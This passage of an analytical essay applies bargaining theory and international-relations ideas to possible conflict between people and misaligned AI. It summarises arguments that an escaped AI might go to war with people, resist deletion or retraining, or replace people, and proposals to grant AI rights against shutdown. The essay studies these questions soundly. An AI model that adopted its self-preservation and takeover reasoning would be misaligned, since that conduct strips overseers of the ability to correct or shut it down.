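The experimental evidence mostly supports designed rules. Without them, selfish agents cheated in single games, handled reputation badly, and in several groups used punishment in ways that made matters worse. The main exception is repeated play, which works best when the same two agents keep meeting. Ruan and Zhang cite a similar result by Dante, who adapted the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom's experiments on shared resources for AI agents. The agents got the most out of the resource when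 they had agreements backed by sanctions, but failed when they could only talk.

People and AI agents can design their own rules without a ruler who decides everything. In Ostrom's experiments, people who could talk repeatedly and set their own sanctions achieved 97 to 100 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 37 per cent when they could not communicate. The contracts that agents wrote in *CoopEval* also worked well, but the agents, unlike Ostrom's participants, relied on someone else's software to enforce the terms. Whoever controls that software has some of a sovereign's power over the agents, even without telling them what to trade.

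## Order between people and powerful AI systems

Suing an AI agent's owner is no help if the AI has escaped the owner's control and pursues aims of its own. It is little help if the AI makes its owner too powerful for any court to control. In both cases, ordinary people may face a much stronger party. But a government or company that commands AI is made up of people, who can die, feel ashamed and fall out with one another, while an escaped AI system may not need food, companionship or a good reputation.

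### A deal that beats war

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AI systems with roughly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. Such conflict can arise when a system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Conflicting goals are not enough to cause a war, since most disputes between states never lead to one. To work out when such goals do lead to war, Goldstein uses political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war.

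Suppose people and AI systems dispute resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting. Both would prefer any agreement that gives each of them more than 40, so the AI systems' share could be anything between 40 and 60.

More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the AI should accept any share above *p*(1 − *d*). People should accept any deal that leaves the AI less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The gap between the two is always *d*. If war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning would want at least 72 per cent of them, and people would do better to let it have up to 92 per cent than to fight. Unequal strength makes the deal worse for the weaker side, but both sides still have a reason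 to reach one.

Goldstein names three obstacles that can still lead to war or make it worse, and expects all of them to be more serious between people and AI than between states.

### Misjudged strength

A war that destroys a fifth of the resources leaves 80 out of 100 for the winner. If both sides think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. Agreement becomes impossible when the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

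States can judge one another's strength by counting tanks and recalling earlier wars, but the winner of a war between people and an AI system would be harder to predict. The system's test scores reveal little about whether it would win, and even its developers may not know how it would pursue a goal. The war might also differ from earlier ones, since the fighting could be mostly digital and germs that kill people do not harm computers. Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal to avoid war, since both sides might be unsure in the same way. But he thinks that the two sides may reason differently, that each has a motive to bluff, and that people who regard AI as a docile tool may assume they would win.

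If people underestimated what an AI could do, the AI might find it hard to correct them. A state can parade its missiles without making them less useful, but if an AI proved it could shut down a power grid by revealing how, it would help engineers fix the weakness.

### A rival that keeps getting stronger

Suppose resources worth 100 are at stake in each of two rounds. The AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war in the first round and a 95 per cent chance in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first round controls the resources in both rounds, but the war destroys a fifth of each round's resources.

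If people fight at once, they can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 a round, or 144 in total. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 76 in the second round, leaving them with no more than 24. Even if it gave them all 100 in the first round, they would end up with at most 124, so they do better to attack. The AI expects only 16 from that war and would promise people 150 of the 200 to avoid it. But once it is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise, and nobody can force it to.

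Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein expects AI's power to grow because more data and computing power make models predictably better, and because AI can help to design its successors. He also cites evidence that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Sudden jumps matter because, as Fearon argued, states can often adjust to a gradual shift in power through a series of small concessions. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Smoother progress would be less dangerous, but it could still be far faster than the rise of any state.

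Some agreements would change the balance of power between people and AI. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI improves. If AI systems had to consent, this limit would have the same problem, because it would affect how powerful they became. Developers and governments could more easily impose the limit before AI could resist, but they would then have to trust one another to keep it.

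### Wars without obvious limits

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war, even without talking, if some boundary is obvious to both. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but not on each other's territory. Schelling called such boundaries *focal points*.

Goldstein's example is a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. An obvious boundary helps give each side that confidence.

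Many of these limits depend on the two sides being alike. An army may spare its enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Tit for tat is also difficult if neither side can respond to the other in kind.

This obstacle seems weaker than the other two. AI depends on data centres, power stations and chip factories, which are large and hard to move. Goldstein suggests adapting a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to create a published "price list" that matches each human city to a group of computers. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A border would be an obvious limit, but AI could grow stronger behind it without people noticing, which would make the first two obstacles worse.

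The model treats people and AI as two united parties. In practice, some people would probably help an AI that paid them, and AI systems might oppose one another. Goldstein replies that the argument requires only that enough AI systems can fight together. Divisions among AI systems would make them easier to resist, but also make peace harder to arrange, because nobody could make promises on behalf of them all.

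Goldstein concedes that such models do not apply once one side is overwhelmingly stronger. They cannot explain how people treat ants, because a person loses almost nothing by stepping on an ant-hill. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, people would be bargaining over whether to keep 1 or 2 per cent of them.

### Rights as a safety measure

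Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law pushes people and misaligned AI towards conflict. The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will. The owner has a motive to do so because any work the AI does for its own goal is wasted from the owner's point of view. The AI has a motive to resist because it cannot achieve its goal if it is deleted. Since police and courts would back the owner, the AI may have reason to treat people in general as enemies.

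Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs multiplied by a thousand: peace brings each side 3,000, and a one-sided attack brings the attacker 5,000. Other payoffs are possible, but they chose these partly because the prisoner's dilemma is the hardest case to solve.

They argue that imposing legal duties on AI would not help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

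A right not to be shut down or reprogrammed looks more promising. Owners could still make the AI work for them, but it would now get 1,500 from obeying instead of nothing, and fighting would bring it only 1,000. People would get 3,500 from its work, compared with 3,000 if they left it alone.

However, this works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI needs over 1,000 and people need over 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could keep the peace. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that cost them money, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger.

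Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which companies already have. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. If either side failed to deliver, the other could go to court. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce thousands of ordinary contracts, and both sides would lose the benefits of future trade if they fought.

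In their model, each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades peace has yielded more than the 5,000 an attack would bring. They leave out discounting and say, mistakenly, that including it would only mean more trades were needed. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, all the trades together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. The AI could therefore discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace if it traded every day, but by only about 0.7 per cent if it traded once a month. The numbers are invented, but in general the yearly gains from trade have to be large compared with what the AI could seize.

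Even when the gains from trade are large enough, the result is another stag hunt, so each side also has to trust the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems the rights early, while people can still take whatever they want from AI, as evidence that people intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and one survey found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But trade doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

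### A remedy that needs courts

Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that power matters more than law by arguing that AI companies, judges and police do not live in anarchy, so changing the law would change how they treat AI. That is fair, but it makes their proposal a domestic solution, because it brings people and AI systems under a common government, as the domestic analogy recommends for states.

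*AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) compares the rights proposed for AI systems to those of companies and nation-states. The comparison with companies is closer, because a court can usually seize the assets of a company that breaks a contract, whereas Nicaragua could not enforce the judgment it won against the United States.

An AI might also doubt that the courts would be impartial, as Locke wanted, because every judge would belong to one of the two sides. A human legislature could repeal the AI's rights or tax away its earnings. Salib and Goldstein answer that governments seldom do this to foreign companies, which cannot vote either, because it would drive away useful trade. But foreign companies can leave, and many have a home government that will complain on their behalf.

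The courts would be useful only while the police and army behind them could overpower the AI. Salib and Goldstein admit that their remedy fails against an AI with nothing to fear from people or nothing to gain from them. They also admit that rights might only delay a war until the AI was rich and strong enough to be sure of winning. To prevent this, they would forbid it to buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight, and would not give it a right to privacy or to copy itself freely. People might also keep a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

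They conclude that rights would probably reduce the danger on balance. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights. If people could control AI in some other way, or avoid building it, letting it grow rich would create a new danger.

### What would people have to sell?

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something useful to offer AI. Salib and Goldstein think people may remain better than AI at some tasks for longer than many expect, but that AI will probably surpass them at every task useful to it. They argue that trade could continue even then, because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its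 machines so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable.

The argument from comparative advantage works only if people don't use up what the AI is short of. People need energy to live, though not advanced chips, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might take the world's supply and let people starve. Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that even if people kept a comparative advantage, their wages could fall below what they need to live on. Settlers who wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants behaved much as this objection suggests. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the stronger side will prefer trading with people to replacing them.

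Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI that doesn't care about people and is too strong for them to punish. If several such AI systems compete, people can move to the one that takes the least from them. If there is only one, it may still limit what it takes so that people keep producing, as a beekeeper leaves a hive enough honey for the winter.

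Suppose the AI can take 10 this year but only 2 a year afterward, because people will have lost the means or the will to work. If it taxes them moderately, it gets 6 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if its discount factor is above (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they do not age. He warns that designing them to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed for safety, could lead them to take the larger amount at once.

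Thompson argues that even an AI with only one chance to steal from people might pay them instead. If people produced only what they needed to live, there would be little to steal, so an AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on trade and banditry in precolonial west-central Africa.

These arguments show that Goldstein's concession need not mean disaster, since a far stronger party may hold back for the sake of future income. But Thompson's model assumes that the AI cannot replace people with machines. If machines using the same land and energy would bring the AI 7 a year, it would do better to remove people than to collect 6 from them in tax. A patient AI would be more willing to pay the initial cost of building the machines. Thompson's result therefore depends on people's work being worth more to the AI than any other use of the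 resources that keep them alive.

### People who command powerful AI

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared advanced AI to a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think roughly ten times as fast as everyone else. He wrote that a national security adviser would wonder whether this country was hostile and whether a dictator or company controlled it. He counted AI companies among those that might misuse such power.

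Comparing powerful AI systems to a country is useful because governments have long experience of foreign powers whose intentions are unclear. But a real country has its own land, and its population can't double in a year. The AI systems would depend on data centres inside existing states, and at first the owners of those data centres could probably switch the systems off. Who gives the systems orders may therefore matter more than the systems' own goals.

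*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could change what makes a state powerful. Wealth and population have mattered most so far, but if AI agents can do the work of skilled people, a state's strength may depend on how many advanced chips it has. AI might also find missile submarines at sea or make missile defences reliable. Either would weaken the threat of retaliation that protects nuclear states. The paper calls the extreme case, in which one state can do as it likes with the rest, a "strategic monopoly".

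"Superintelligence Strategy" compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés, however, had many thousands of indigenous allies, without whom he would probably have lost. A state with superintelligence might likewise find allies among weaker states that feared their neighbours more than they feared it.

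Rivals might attack before a monopoly became possible. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to be similarly tempted over AI. They propose using this danger as a deterrent. If any state tried to gain a monopoly, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. They think the major powers are already close to this position. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, some openness about what data centres are being used for, and building them far from cities.

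Deterrence by sabotage is riskier than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone will notice, but a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A government may lose its chance by waiting, or start a war over ordinary research by acting early. The arrangement also mainly protects states that can carry out sabotage themselves. Other states, such as Botswana, would have to hope that the great powers kept one another in check.

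It does even less for people whose own government commands the AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. AI soldiers and police might not refuse such orders. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could also make a totalitarian government unshakable. A ruler who no longer needed people's work would lose one of the reasons for restraint that Thompson describes.

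Oil wealth gives some idea of what could happen, because it lets a government raise money without much help from its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has saved much of the income for the public. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s, and its ruling family grew rich while much of the population stayed poor. Human rulers can share wealth they could have kept, but they are much more likely to when voters and courts can already hold them to account.

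### Which conditions of order hold?

Several features of states help them live together without a government, but AI systems may lack some of these features. For example, a state usually expects to exist in fifty years, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation. An AI system could last as long, since anyone with its files can run it again, but companies soon replace their models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, less than two years after releasing it. An AI that expects to be replaced that soon has little to gain from keeping promises, unless it expects its successors to share its aims.

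The two sides are also vulnerable in different ways. An AI with copies in many countries could be harder to destroy than a state, while people would remain as easy to kill as in Hobbes's time. Shared practices are more promising because today's AI systems, unlike the strangers in Wendt's first meeting, have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including much of what people have written about promises and law. But an AI system could understand a practice without respecting it.

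| Condition among states | People and AI with aims of its own | People and those who command far stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to destroy | Partly. People live all over the world, but a disease could reach most of them. AI can survive as hidden copies. | Partly. Nuclear-armed states are hard to destroy unless AI defeats their deterrents. Single citizens are easy to arrest or kill. |
| Able to retaliate | For now. People control the electricity and chip factories that AI needs, but could lose that control. | Partly. Rival powers can sabotage data centres. Citizens can strike or rebel, but with less effect if AI does the work and the policing. |
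| Long-lived | Uncertain. AI can last indefinitely, but companies often replace it within a few years. | Mostly. Governments and large companies expect to last, though a leader may see a single chance to seize power. |
| Slow shifts in power | No. AI can improve greatly within months. | No. One breakthrough could put its owner far ahead. |
| Rivals among the strong | Possible. Competing AI systems might restrain one another, but they might also combine against people. | Yes, while several states and companies have advanced AI. No, if one gains a monopoly. |
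| Shared practices | Partly. AI knows human rules, but the two sides have no settled limits on force and no court that both have reason to trust. | Yes. They share laws, treaties and moral ideas, but the strong may stop respecting them once nobody can object. |
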